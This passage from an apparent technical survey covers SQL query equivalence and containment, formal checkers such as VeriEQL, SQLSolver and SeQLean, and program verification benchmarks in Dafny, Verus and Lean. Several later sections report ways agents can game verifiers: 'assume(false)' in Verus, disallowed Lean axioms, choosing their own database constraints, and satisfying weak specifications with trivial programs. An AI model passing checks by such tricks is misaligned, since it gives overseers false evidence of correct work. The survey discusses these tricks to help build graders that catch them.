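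A grader that uses bag semantics would reject C, and whether that is right depends on how the rows are used. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries* (Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan, 1995) gives an example. A company wants to know, for each factory and warehouse in the same city, how many transport units are based there. One query joins the factory, warehouse and transport tables. Another joins the transport table twice, once to the factories and once to the warehouses. Both find the same pairs of factory and warehouse, but in a city with three transport units the first returns each pair three times, which is the correct count, and the second returns it nine times.

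### Containment and Hilbert's tenth problem

Under bag semantics, one query is contained in another if it never returns any row more often than the other does. Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan proved, by translating polynomials into queries, that no program can decide this for unions of conjunctive queries.

Let X and Y be tables with one column each, and suppose a value occurs *x* times in X and *y* times in Y. Joining X with Y returns the value *xy* times, and joining X with itself returns it *x*² times. SQL's UNION ALL adds the counts, so combining two copies of the join of X with Y returns the value 2*xy* times, and combining the self-joins of X and Y returns it *x*² + *y*² times. The first query is contained in the second because 2*xy* ≤ *x*² + *y*² for all whole numbers. The difference between the two sides is (*x* − *y*)², which is never negative.

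Other inequalities are harder to settle. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that there is no such method. Let A be a polynomial. The equation A = 0 has no solution in non-negative whole numbers exactly when A² ≥ 1 for every choice of values. Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan multiply both sides by a new variable, so that every term contains at least one variable and can become a query:

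$$x_0 \le x_0A^2 \quad\text{for all non-negative whole numbers}$$

They then expand A², move any negative terms to the left, and turn each side into a union of queries. With a program that decided containment, they could determine whether the equation has a solution.

The same translation shows why equivalence is easier. Two polynomials are equal for all whole numbers only if they have the same coefficients, which a program can compare. For example, 2*xy* and *x*² + *y*² are equal whenever *x* = *y*, but their coefficients differ, so the two unions are not equivalent.

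In 2006 T. S. Jayram, Phokion Kolaitis and Erik Vee used another variant of Hilbert's problem to prove that bag containment is also undecidable for single conjunctive queries with ≠ conditions. The queries in their proof need on the order of 10¹⁸ such conditions, far more than any person or agent would write, so the result leaves open how hard it is to decide containment for short queries.

Badia, Noguera and colleagues (2026) report in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* that, as of October 2026, it was still unknown whether a program can decide bag containment for plain conjunctive queries. Chaudhuri and Vardi stated a lower bound, that the problem is at least as hard as anything in Π₂ᵖ, but Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2025) point out in *Bag Semantics Query Containment* that nobody has published a proof.

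Some special cases are settled. *Bag Query Containment and Information Theory* (Abo Khamis and Ngo, 2019) restricts the form of the containing query and decides containment in exponential time, using inequalities about entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, September 2026) instead requires the contained query to be *join-uniform*. This means that within each group of atoms linked by letters that the query does not return, every atom contains all of the group's unreturned letters. For example, a query that returns only a count of matches is join-uniform if its atoms are R(y, z) and S(y, z), but not if they are R(y, z) and S(z, w), because the first atom lacks w.

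Konstantinidis and colleagues turn the containment question into an inequality between a single product and a polynomial. Such inequalities are undecidable in general, but a program can solve the ones that join-uniform queries produce by comparing how fast the terms grow. The containing query can be any conjunctive query. The result assumes that stored tables have no duplicate rows, and its upper bound on running time is doubly exponential, so it is far from a usable grader.

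### Where the boundary lies

The table lists the main results, most of which Badia and colleagues collect. "Negated atoms" means the limited negation described above, with a fixed maximum number of columns. For bags, that negation has more than one definition, and the table uses the one Badia and colleagues adopt.

| Query class | Semantics | Equivalence | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Set | Decidable, NP-complete | Decidable, NP-complete |
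| Conjunctive | Bag | Decidable, as hard as graph isomorphism | Open |
| Unions of conjunctive | Set | Decidable, NP-complete | Decidable, NP-complete |
| Unions of conjunctive | Bag | Decidable, as hard as graph isomorphism | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive with ≠ | Set | Decidable, Π₂ᵖ-complete | Decidable, Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Conjunctive with ≠ | Bag | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive with negated atoms | Set | Decidable, Π₂ᵖ-complete | Decidable, Π₂ᵖ-complete |
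| Conjunctive with negated atoms | Bag | Decidable, as hard as graph isomorphism | Open |
| Unions with negated atoms | Bag | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive with COUNT(*) and GROUP BY, no duplicates in stored tables | Counts per group | Decidable, as hard as graph isomorphism | Open (is each count at most the other's?) |
| Recursive, without negation | Set | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| All first-order queries | Set or bag | Undecidable | Undecidable |

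A grader that compares a query with a gold query needs the equivalence column, which is the more favourable one. Containment matters for other questions, such as whether a rewritten query could ever reveal more than the original.

The result for COUNT(*) follows from the one for bags. Abo Khamis and Ngo point out that counting the rows in each group gives the same information as returning those rows with their duplicates. Two COUNT(*) queries are therefore equivalent when their underlying conjunctive queries return the same number of copies of every row.

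A recursive query can follow a chain of rows of any length, for example to find everyone a doctor's patients might reach through referrals. Oded Shmueli showed in 1987 that recursion makes equivalence undecidable even without negation. Suppose each link in a chain is labeled with a letter, so that the chain spells a word. A recursive query can find the chains whose words follow a given grammar, and two such queries are equivalent exactly when their grammars allow the same words. No program can decide, for every pair of grammars that recursion can express, whether they allow the same words.

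### Everyday SQL features

Real queries often fall outside these classes, sometimes because of details in the data. The theorems assume that no value is missing, but SQL marks a missing value with NULL and treats any comparison with NULL as "unknown". If a is NULL in some row of R, the first of the two queries above returns that row, but the self-join drops it because SQL does not treat NULL as equal to itself. The two queries then return different results even under set semantics.

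*Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives another case, using three common ways to ask for everything in R that is not in S. R contains 1 and NULL, and S contains only NULL. The query with NOT IN returns nothing, the one with NOT EXISTS returns both values, and the one with EXCEPT returns only 1. A checker that ignored NULL would treat all three as equivalent. It is less clear how often this matters. The paper reports that replacing SQL's three-valued logic with ordinary true-or-false logic would change the result of only one query across two standard benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-DS. But experts wrote those queries, and an agent's mistakes may involve NULL more often.

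Many queries use GROUP BY with functions other than COUNT, and whether duplicates matter depends on the function. Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan describe an employee who works five hours in each of two departments. If a query removes duplicate pairs of name and hours, the maximum is still five, but the sum falls from ten to five. Duplicates can also make a sum too large. In an example from Aref and colleagues, a customer named Jane places one order for $1,000 that includes a laptop and a phone. A natural query for spending on electronics joins orders to items, so the order appears twice and Jane's total is $2,000. Adding DISTINCT to the final result doesn't help, because the database system has already computed the sum.

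One way to avoid the double count is to test for a matching item with EXISTS, which checks whether at least one such row exists and does not repeat the order for each match. Such queries mix the two semantics, because duplicates count in the outer query but not in the inner one. Chirkova shows that equivalence is decidable for a large class of these queries, which appears to include all those that SQL can express with equality conditions alone. In one of Chirkova's examples, a query lists the sales on 1 January for which some sale has the same store, item and amount. As long as none of those three columns is NULL, every sale matches itself, so the inner query is redundant and the checker can remove it.

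None of the decidable cases in the table covers LIMIT, which keeps only the first few rows of a result. If the query doesn't sort its rows, the database system may choose which ones to return, so two runs of the same query can differ and the definition of equivalence doesn't apply. If the query does sort them, a request for the latest examination returns a row only if no later one exists, which combines negation with a comparison. A conjunctive query can't express this, because adding rows to a database never removes any of its answers, whereas adding a newer examination removes the old one from the result. Window functions, which compute a value for each row from the rows around it, cause the same problem. A patient's rank by age, for example, changes when the hospital admits someone older.

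The Behcet request from the hospital database also combines several features. Its date range needs comparisons, and one of the two queries counts rows while the other counts distinct ids. Each feature is fairly well understood on its own, but a checker has to handle all of them together.

### Languages kept small so that they can be analysed

Language designers can also choose the analysis they want first, then leave out any feature that would make it impossible. Aref and colleagues, who helped design Rel, argue for part of this approach. Rel is a data language without NULL or duplicates, and they point out that set semantics would restore the containment tests lost in SQL. But Rel is meant for whole applications and includes recursion, so equivalence in the full language is still undecidable.

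Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023, goes much further. It is a language for authorization policies, the rules by which an application decides who may do what. This policy lets people view anything they own:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. Cedar refuses a request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that begins with "forbid" overrides any permission. Policies can compare values, test whether someone belongs to a group, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". They cannot use loops or recursion, or change data.

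Negation does not make equivalence undecidable here because a Cedar policy has no quantifiers such as "for every row" or "there is a row". It refers to a fixed number of people, documents and groups, however many the application stores. A translator can therefore turn a question about two sets of policies into a formula that an SMT solver can, in principle, always decide. Two sets are equivalent if they allow exactly the same requests, and the first is contained in the second if it allows nothing that the second refuses. If the property being checked fails, the solver produces a request that the two sets treat differently. So if an administrator asks an agent to tidy up a company's policies, a grader can prove that the new version grants no access that the old one refused.

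The restrictions also rule out some reasonable policies. An agent that can write only Cedar cannot express "allow this if at least three managers have approved it", because Cedar cannot count the members of a set that meet a condition. Nor can it express "no more than ten downloads a day", because a policy cannot refer to earlier requests. The application can compute these numbers and pass them to Cedar with each request, but it does so in ordinary code, which the proof about the policies does not cover.

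The loss would be greater for database queries. An agent limited to conjunctive queries under set semantics could list the patients with Behcet disease who were not admitted, as long as a column records whether each patient was admitted. It could not count those patients, find the youngest, or list the patients who have never had an examination.

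## Solver experiments: formal equivalence checkers on SQL

Much everyday SQL falls outside the classes for which equivalence is decidable, so any checker that accepts it has limits. Bounded checkers accept a wide range of SQL but check only databases up to a fixed size, while unbounded provers cover databases of every size but give no verdict when they find no proof. Most of these tools come from work on query optimisers, which rewrite a query into a faster one and must not change its result. A grader can use the same tools to compare the agent's query with the reference query.

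### A database made of unknowns

He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, describe the bounded checker that Klopfenstein and colleagues extended and ran on the Behcet queries. The earlier pair of queries, for ids above 1 and ids above 2 on a table of one row, is small enough to show the whole encoding. Write *x* for the unknown id. A query may return nothing, so each possible output row has a flag, Del, which is true if the row is absent. Let *a* be the output row of the query for ids above 1, with id *y*, and let *b* be the output row of the query for ids above 2, with id *z*. The checker writes one formula for each query:

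$$(x>1 \rightarrow y=x \wedge \neg \mathrm{Del}(a)) \wedge (x\le 1 \rightarrow \mathrm{Del}(a))$$

$$(x>2 \rightarrow z=x \wedge \neg \mathrm{Del}(b)) \wedge (x\le 2 \rightarrow \mathrm{Del}(b))$$

It then requires the outputs to differ, which means that either exactly one of *a* and *b* is present, or both are present and *y* ≠ *z*. As before, only *x* = 2 meets all the conditions, since it leaves *a* present and *b* absent.

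For a bound of five, VeriEQL gives each table five unknown rows. Any of them may be absent, so one formula also covers all the smaller tables. Two outputs match if each row occurs the same number of times in both. If the queries sort their results, the checker compares the outputs position by position. The computation required grows quickly with the bound, because joining two tables of *n* unknown rows gives *n*² possible output rows, and joining three gives *n*³.

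VeriEQL handles NULL, outer joins, sorting and several kinds of constraint on the data, whereas Cosette, an earlier bounded checker, assumes that no value is NULL and ignores declared constraints. VeriEQL does not handle LIMIT or inner queries that refer to the current row of the outer query. It originally stored each date as a single number, so it could compare dates but not extract the year, which BIRD's full Behcet reference query requires. Klopfenstein and colleagues replaced that number with three, for the year, month and day.

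### Proofs for tables of any size

SQLSolver and QED translate a query into an expression for the number of copies of each row it returns, because a prover that covers tables of every size cannot list the unknown rows. Joins multiply these numbers and UNION ALL adds them, as in the proof about bag containment. A WHERE condition multiplies the number by 1 if the row satisfies it and by 0 otherwise, and DISTINCT turns any positive number into 1.

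Wang, Pan and Cheung (2024), in *QED*, give an example with an unnecessary join:

```
SELECT R.a FROM R JOIN S ON R.a = S.k

SELECT R.a FROM R JOIN S AS s1 ON R.a = s1.k
                  JOIN S AS s2 ON R.a = s2.k
```

If the value *a* occurs R(*a*) times in R and S(*a*) times in S, one query returns it R(*a*)·S(*a*) times and the other returns it R(*a*)·S(*a*)² times. When k is unique in S, S(*a*) is 0 or 1, so the two counts are equal, which proves the queries equivalent for tables of any size. Without the key constraint, a value that occurs once in R and twice in S is returned twice by one query and four times by the other.

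Queries that drop columns are harder. To count the copies of a result row, the prover has to add up the rows that could have produced it, over every possible value of the dropped columns, and it cannot write out an infinite sum. SPES, a prover from 2022, largely avoids the problem. It rewrites both queries into a standard form and uses an SMT solver only to compare their conditions, so it struggles when the two forms have different structures. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Query Equivalence Using Linear Integer Arithmetic*, built SQLSolver for such cases. One of their queries lists the rows with *y* ≤ 1000 and then, after UNION ALL, those with *y* > 1000 and *z* < 500. The other has the single condition *y* ≤ 1000 OR *z* < 500. The queries agree because, for every row,

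$$[y\le 1000]+[y>1000]\cdot[z<500]=[y\le 1000 \text{ or } z<500]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. But the first query leads to two infinite sums and the second to one. SQLSolver expresses them in an extension of linear integer arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but no products of unknowns. A known procedure then removes the sums, and an SMT solver can do the rest. The equation assumes that *y* is never missing. If *y* is NULL and *z* is 100, only the query with OR returns the row.

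Aggregates such as SUM and AVG cause a different difficulty. QED treats each one as an unknown function that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. It therefore cannot prove that an average is a sum divided by a count. SeQLean, the system by Gadgil and colleagues, defines aggregates as actual arithmetic in Lean, so its proofs can use Mathlib, a large library of proved mathematics. One of their examples amounts to comparing these queries:

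```
SELECT site FROM readings GROUP BY site
HAVING AVG(x*x) >= AVG(x)*AVG(x)

SELECT site FROM readings GROUP BY site
```

The HAVING clause never removes a group. For a group with *n* values and mean *μ*,

$$\mathrm{AVG}(x^2)-\mathrm{AVG}(x)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2\ge 0$$

The two queries are equivalent because a variance is never negative, and SeQLean's automatic search proves them equivalent for groups of every size. Gadgil and colleagues report that VeriEQL confirmed the equivalence only for tables of up to three rows before timing out, and that QED found no proof.

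However, SeQLean models decimal columns as exact fractions, and many databases store them as rounded floating-point numbers. The proof is valid for exact arithmetic but does not cover those databases. In standard double precision, with the values added one at a time, a group of three rows that all hold 0.1 has an AVG(x\*x) slightly below AVG(x)\*AVG(x), so the HAVING clause removes it.

| Tool | Database sizes | Duplicates | Handles | Main gaps |
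|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEQL | Up to a bound | Counted | NULL, sorting, CASE, many constraints | LIMIT, some inner queries, variance functions |
| SPES | All | Counted | Joins, arithmetic in conditions | Sorting, INTERSECT, most constraints |
| SQLSolver | All | Counted | Queries with different structures, sorting | Identities that depend on products of unknowns |
| QED | All | Counted | NULL, keys, conditions on rows | Arithmetic of aggregates, sorting, LIMIT |
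| SeQLean | All | Ignored | Arithmetic of aggregates, constraints of any form | Row order, LIMIT |

Like SeQLean with its random databases, the QED project pairs its prover with a separate search for counterexamples.

### Results on benchmarks

Most evaluations use test cases from Apache Calcite, an open-source query optimiser. Each case pairs a query with a rewritten version that should be equivalent, so results on Calcite mostly measure how many equivalent pairs a checker can confirm and show little about how well it detects non-equivalent ones. To test detection, He and colleagues collected 23,994 queries that users had submitted to LeetCode, a programming practice website, and that the site's tests had accepted. They paired each with a correct query they wrote themselves. Their Literature set contains 64 pairs from earlier research.

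| Tool | Benchmark | Pairs | Found equivalent | Found different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEQL | LeetCode | 23,994 | 14,905, up to a bound | 3,586 |
| VeriEQL | Calcite | 397 | 261, up to a bound | 4 |
| VeriEQL | Literature | 64 | 34, up to a bound | 29 |
| SQLSolver | Calcite | 232 | 232 | – |
| SQLSolver | Spark SQL | 127 | 114 | – |
| SQLSolver | TPC-C and TPC-H | 41 | 38 | – |
| QED | Calcite, older version | 232 | 147 | – |
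| QED | Calcite, newer version | 444 | 299 | – |
| QED | CockroachDB | 1,287 | 979 | – |
| SeQLean | Calcite | 397 | 112 | 0 |
| SeQLean | Literature | 64 | 27 | 15 |

The scores in the table can't be used to rank the tools, because there are three versions of the Calcite set, the time limits differ, and SeQLean ignores duplicate rows while the other tools count them. VeriEQL may also label a pair "equivalent" after checking only that the queries agree on tables of one row. Of the LeetCode pairs in VeriEQL's "equivalent" column, 71% reached a bound of five rows within ten minutes, 28% reached ten and 3% reached a hundred. Reported scores can differ even for the same tool on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that SPES proves 95 of the 232 Calcite pairs, while Ding and colleagues report 99.

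SeQLean's results are the most recent in the table. Its automatic tactic (a program that searches for a proof in Lean) proved 110 of the 393 Calcite pairs labelled equivalent. On the Literature set, it proved 26 pairs, and the random search found counterexamples for another 8. Gadgil and colleagues then gave the unresolved pairs to a language model. The prompt contains the statement to prove, the table definitions and up to 200 relevant entries from SeQLean's library. The model replies with a proof or a database on which the queries should differ. Lean checks the reply, and if a proof fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for at most five rounds.

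The model added two proofs on Calcite, and one proof and seven counterexamples on Literature, bringing the settled Literature pairs to 42 of 64. A wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a wrong verdict, because Lean checks every suggestion. A language model is therefore much safer in this role than as a judge whose answer is final. The gain on Calcite is small, partly because SeQLean cannot translate 136 of the pairs into Lean.

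In one worked example, a query keeps only groups in which the square of AVG(x\*y) is at most AVG(x\*x)\*AVG(y\*y). The filter also removes nothing, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but the automatic tactic could not prove this because its library lacked the inequality for averages. Gadgil and colleagues added one general lemma by hand, and the tactic then finished the proof. A person or a model can extend the prover in this way without anyone having to trust the addition.

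### Right answers without a verdict

SeQLean's largest group of failures on Calcite is the 136 pairs it cannot translate. Another 128 hit a time or computing limit, and on 21 the search tried every available option without finding a proof. The untranslated pairs need a translator that covers more SQL, the interrupted searches need more time, and the rest need better proof methods. Lean ends some interrupted searches with the same exit code as a translation error, so Gadgil and colleagues would have misclassified 82 pairs if they had relied on that code.

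A grader that used only the automatic tactic and accepted only proved answers would have rejected 283 of the 393 equivalent Calcite pairs. VeriEQL is less restrictive but still could not handle about 23% of the LeetCode pairs.

### Agreement up to the bound

Bounded checkers can also produce false accepts. He et al. examined all 34 Literature pairs on which VeriEQL found no difference and concluded that 7 were not equivalent. In one pair, both queries list airlines with more than 1,000 flights, but one counts flights by full date and the other only by day of the month, so it combines flights on 5 January with those on 5 February. An agent could easily make this mistake, and a database needs more than 1,000 rows to expose it.

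Query pairs that pass the check but are not equivalent seem uncommon. He et al. checked a sample of 50 LeetCode pairs that had passed and found all of them equivalent, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. They cite the "small-scope hypothesis", that a few rows are enough to reveal most mistakes in queries. The exceptions they name are mostly queries with LIMIT or with a count compared against a large number, so a grader could recognise many risky cases from the query's text.

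Gadgil and colleagues give an example of a passed check that is weak evidence of equivalence. Two queries ask for weather stations with more than 150 rainy days in a year. A bounded checker set to two rows per table reported within seconds that they were equivalent, and they are. But no station can have more than 150 rainy days in such small tables, so both queries returned nothing on every database the checker considered. It would also have reported equivalence if one query had used a threshold of 200.

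The seven misjudged pairs also affect SeQLean's results, because Gadgil and colleagues take their labels from VeriEQL's evaluation. They label 29 Literature pairs as different, the same number VeriEQL refuted, and the other 35 as equivalent. If He and colleagues' inspection is right, at most 28 pairs are equivalent when duplicates count. SeQLean's 27 proofs would be close to that maximum, unless some hold only because SeQLean ignores duplicates.

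### When the model of SQL is wrong

A checker with sound logic can still give wrong results if it mistranslates the SQL. SeQLean's search returned 15 counterexamples on Calcite. Lean verified all of them, but none came from the four query pairs known to differ. Gadgil and colleagues discarded all 15 as artefacts of their own model. They blame the translation from SQL text into Lean, which no proof covers, and also note that the search ignored the tables' declared keys.

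A translation error can make SeQLean miss a true equivalence, if it makes equal queries look different, or prove a false one, if it erases a real difference. The SeQLean paper argues that only the first can happen, but SeQLean reads ORDER BY and gives it no effect, so it can prove that a list sorted from highest to lowest is equivalent to one sorted from lowest to highest.

Wang and colleagues found an error in SPES that could have the same consequence. A LEFT JOIN keeps every row of the left table, even if the right table is empty. SPES rewrites a LEFT JOIN whose condition is always true as a cross join, which returns nothing when the right table is empty. In their test, this rule made SPES miss a true equivalence, but it should also let SPES accept a cross join where the reference has a LEFT JOIN.

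Running each counterexample in a real database system catches many errors of this kind, but it assumes that the system is correct. For two of VeriEQL's 3,586 LeetCode counterexamples, the queries gave equal results in MySQL, so the counterexamples looked false. He et al. traced both cases to a bug in MySQL, which its developers confirmed and classed as serious.

### Databases that could not exist

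A counterexample is useless if it violates constraints that the real data obeys. When He and colleagues made VeriEQL ignore the declared constraints, it produced 11,390 counterexamples on LeetCode, of which only 2,754 were genuine. With the constraints, it found 3,584 genuine ones, not counting two that the MySQL bug obscured. Without the constraints, VeriEQL therefore missed real differences as well as reporting false ones, presumably because the search stops at the first database on which the queries differ, even if that database violates the constraints.

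The remedy is to give the checker the database's constraints, either as extra conditions on the unknown rows or as assumptions in the theorem. Gadgil and colleagues describe a query for orders whose customer is in the customer table. If a declared foreign key guarantees that every order has a listed customer, the condition removes no rows, and SeQLean proves the query equivalent to one without it. Without that key declared, SeQLean finds a counterexample with one order and no customers.

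Someone has to confirm that the constraint is true, because assuming a false one can let the checker prove a wrong query equivalent to the intended one. Enforcement by the database system guarantees that a constraint holds, but a declared constraint may not be enforced. SQL Server, for instance, marks a foreign key that it has not validated as untrusted and doesn't use it to simplify queries. Other constraints come from programs that look for patterns in stored data, and the next row may break the pattern. Some are business rules missing from the schema, such as total = quantity × price, which only the people responsible for the data can confirm. In the workflow Gadgil and colleagues propose, the data's owners supply the constraints and the agent supplies the queries. This separation matters because an agent that could choose the constraints could make almost any pair of queries equivalent.

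SeQLean can reduce the owners' work by removing candidate constraints one at a time and reporting which ones the proof depends on. In one test, replacing the sum of quantity × price with the sum of a stored total was valid only under the business rule above. Without that rule, SeQLean found a counterexample, a row with quantity 0 and a stored total of 1. It also reported that two other candidate constraints were unnecessary.

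### Two translations and no reference

All of this assumes a reference query, which live requests don't have. For these requests, SeQLean's makers propose "proof challenges", consistency tests that a wrong translation is unlikely to pass. The simplest, described earlier, compares two translations, one written for speed and the other for readability. Another tests containment. For example, the result of a query for eligible voters in a constituency should be contained in the result of a simpler query for everyone aged 18 or over.

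The method suits small errors that tests tend to miss. Emergence AI's *Formal Verification of SQL Queries in Lean for Enhanced Accuracy*, an earlier account of the system, discusses a query for first-time voters, where the voting age is 18 and the last election was five years ago. The correct condition, after fixing a sign error in the account, is an age of at least 18 and below 23. A query with "at most 23" differs only for people aged exactly 23. A random database may contain nobody of that age who meets the query's other conditions, so a test could miss the error, while a prover does not depend on the database including such a person.

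If a valid counterexample shows that the translations disagree and the request has only one reading, at least one translation is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the translations may share a mistake. Gadgil and colleagues assume that shared mistakes are rare but report no measurement of how often they occur, and Emergence AI lists measuring the gain in accuracy as future work.

The assumption that mistakes are independent matters a great deal. Suppose each translation is right 70% of the time. If mistakes are independent, both translations are wrong in 9% of cases. If one in twenty of those pairs contains the same mistake, about 99% of equivalent pairs are right. But if the model misreads 15% of requests the same way every time and makes independent slips on the others, only about 79% of equivalent pairs are right, even if each translation is still right 70% of the time and no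 two slips coincide.

Two translations by the same model are likely to share misreadings. Even a human annotator and a text-to-SQL system, which have less in common, both failed to check in the Behcet example that the diagnosis came after the test. *VeriPIE* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that queries sampled from the same model can share errors. Its system generates many candidate queries and chooses among them using bounded checks and other rules. On Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, applying new selection rules to another system's candidates raised accuracy from 65.7% to about 68.4%. On BIRD, the full *VeriPIE* system scored 68.9%, against 68.5% for the other system. These experiments do not measure how often equivalent candidates are both wrong, but they suggest that comparing a model's queries with one another removes only a small part of its errors.

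Gadgil and colleagues took pairs of independently generated answers to Spider 2.0 questions, all already validated as correct, and printed three pairs that SeQLean proved equivalent. In one pair, the queries differ only in the names of intermediate results. In another, the only difference is that one query explicitly converts a number to text, and in the third, it is that one query repeats an expression where the other uses its name. Queries this similar could easily contain the same mistake, and proving them equivalent would not reveal it. More varied translations, or translations from different models, would make agreement more informative but would probably also make the proofs harder to find.

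## Proof experiments: programs verified against a written specification

Two SQL translations can agree and still both misread the request. For ordinary programs, a person or a model can write a separate specification, and a prover can check the agent's program against it for every possible input. Most specifications have two parts. The *precondition* is what the program may assume about its input, and the *postcondition* is what must then be true of its output. For a program C with precondition P and postcondition Q, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the claim that needs a proof as

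$$\forall x,y:\quad P(x)\wedge y=C(x)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(x,y)$$

### Proving a loop correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. This Dafny program finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| && a[k] == m
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
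    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition, after "requires", is that the list is not empty. The postcondition, after "ensures", is that the result is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it. A loop may run any number of times, so the prover cannot follow it pass by pass and instead relies on *invariants*, statements that are true before every pass. Here they together mean "m is the largest of the first i numbers".

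The invariants hold at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first number. If they hold before a pass, they hold after it, because m changes exactly when the next number is larger. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, and the invariants become the postcondition. The loop must end because i gets closer to the length on each pass. Dafny turns each of these steps into a formula and gives it to an SMT solver. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

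In Lean, the agent writes the proof itself, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. How hard the proof is to write depends on how the agent wrote the program. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two Lean programs that find a maximum. One compares the first number with the maximum of the rest, and its proof follows the same pattern. The other keeps a running maximum, and its proof needs an extra lemma about every possible starting value. Agents that planned the program and the proof together solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler methods.

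A valid proof covers every input that meets the precondition, which no finite set of tests can do for a program with unlimited inputs. If the grader still passes a wrong program, one of the few possible causes is a fault in the checking itself. In Verus, `assume(false)` makes the checker accept a false statement, from which anything follows. In Lean, an agent can add an *axiom*, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports 100 solved tasks under a benchmark's own rules, but 96 after excluding proofs that use disallowed axioms.

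A grader can find such tricks mechanically, but no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user wanted (Lahiri, 2024, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*).

Vericoding means generating a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) screened every solution for known tricks and stopped the models from editing the specifications. They then read a random sample of accepted solutions, five for each language and source of tasks, and found no further cheating. But about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs therefore established something other than what the task's writers had intended.

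### The sorting example

Suppose the request is to sort a list of numbers, and the postcondition is that the output is in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies the postcondition, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is valid and takes a line or two.

Requiring the output to have the same length as the input excludes that program, but not one that returns a list of zeros. Requiring the same values as well excludes the zeros, but still lets a program turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3. The condition that repairs the specification is that the output is a *permutation* of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both. For the input 3, 1, 1, the four versions treat five possible outputs as follows:

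| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same length, same values | In order, permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3 (right) | admits | admits | admits | admits |
| empty list | admits | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 0, 0, 0 | admits | admits | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3, 3 | admits | admits | admits | rejects |
| 3, 1, 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The last version allows exactly one output for each list of numbers, but it can still fall short of the intent. If a program sorts a list of patients by age, two patients of the same age may come out in either order, even if the person asking wanted them in order of arrival. The specification also doesn't limit running time, so a program may try every permutation until it finds one that is in order. Li and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes met formal specifications with exponential-time programs of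 this sort, and added an instruction about the expected method to each task.

A bad precondition is just as harmful. If a sorting specification requires the input to be sorted already, a program that returns its input unchanged is provably correct, even when the specification also requires the output to be a sorted permutation of the input.

Published benchmarks contain specifications as weak as "the output is in order". One example is from FVAPPS, a benchmark with machine-written specifications. In this task, a candidate can win each voter by paying them or by waiting until enough other voters have joined, and the program must find the lowest total cost of winning everyone. The specification requires only that the cost is not negative, does not exceed the cost of paying everyone, and is zero in some simple cases. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program that always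 returns 0 satisfies this specification.

### Scores for each stage

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *CLEVER*, both in Lean, measure the stages separately. *VERINA* has 189 programming tasks, each with a description, a reference program, a reference specification and tests. In each of *CLEVER*'s 161 tasks, the model must first write a specification from the description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the hidden reference.

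| Benchmark and task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: write the program (graded by tests) | 72.6% | – |
| VERINA: write the specification | 52.3% | – |
| VERINA: prove the given program correct | 4.9%, later 96.8% | 100% |
| VERINA: write and prove a program for a given specification | – | 77.2% |
| CLEVER: write a specification and prove it equivalent to the reference | 3 of 161 | 67 of 161 |
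| CLEVER: write a program and prove it correct | 14 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
| CLEVER: both | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| Vericoding, Dafny | 82% | – |
| Vericoding, Verus | 44% | – |
| Vericoding, Lean | 27% | – |

The vericoding figures count a task as solved if any one of nine models solved it. The tasks differ between languages, so the figures do not show that Dafny is three times as easy as Lean. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, therefore uses 77 tasks with identical specifications in all three languages. Li and colleagues' best score was 48.1% on the Lean version and 22.2% on tasks they derived from real software libraries, where specifications relate several functions to one another.

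In the 2025 VERINA results, proof was by far the weakest stage. The best general-purpose model proved 4.9% of the programs correct in one attempt, and a specialised prover 11.2%. By December, Shanker (2025) had reported in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had settled 183 of the 189 statements.

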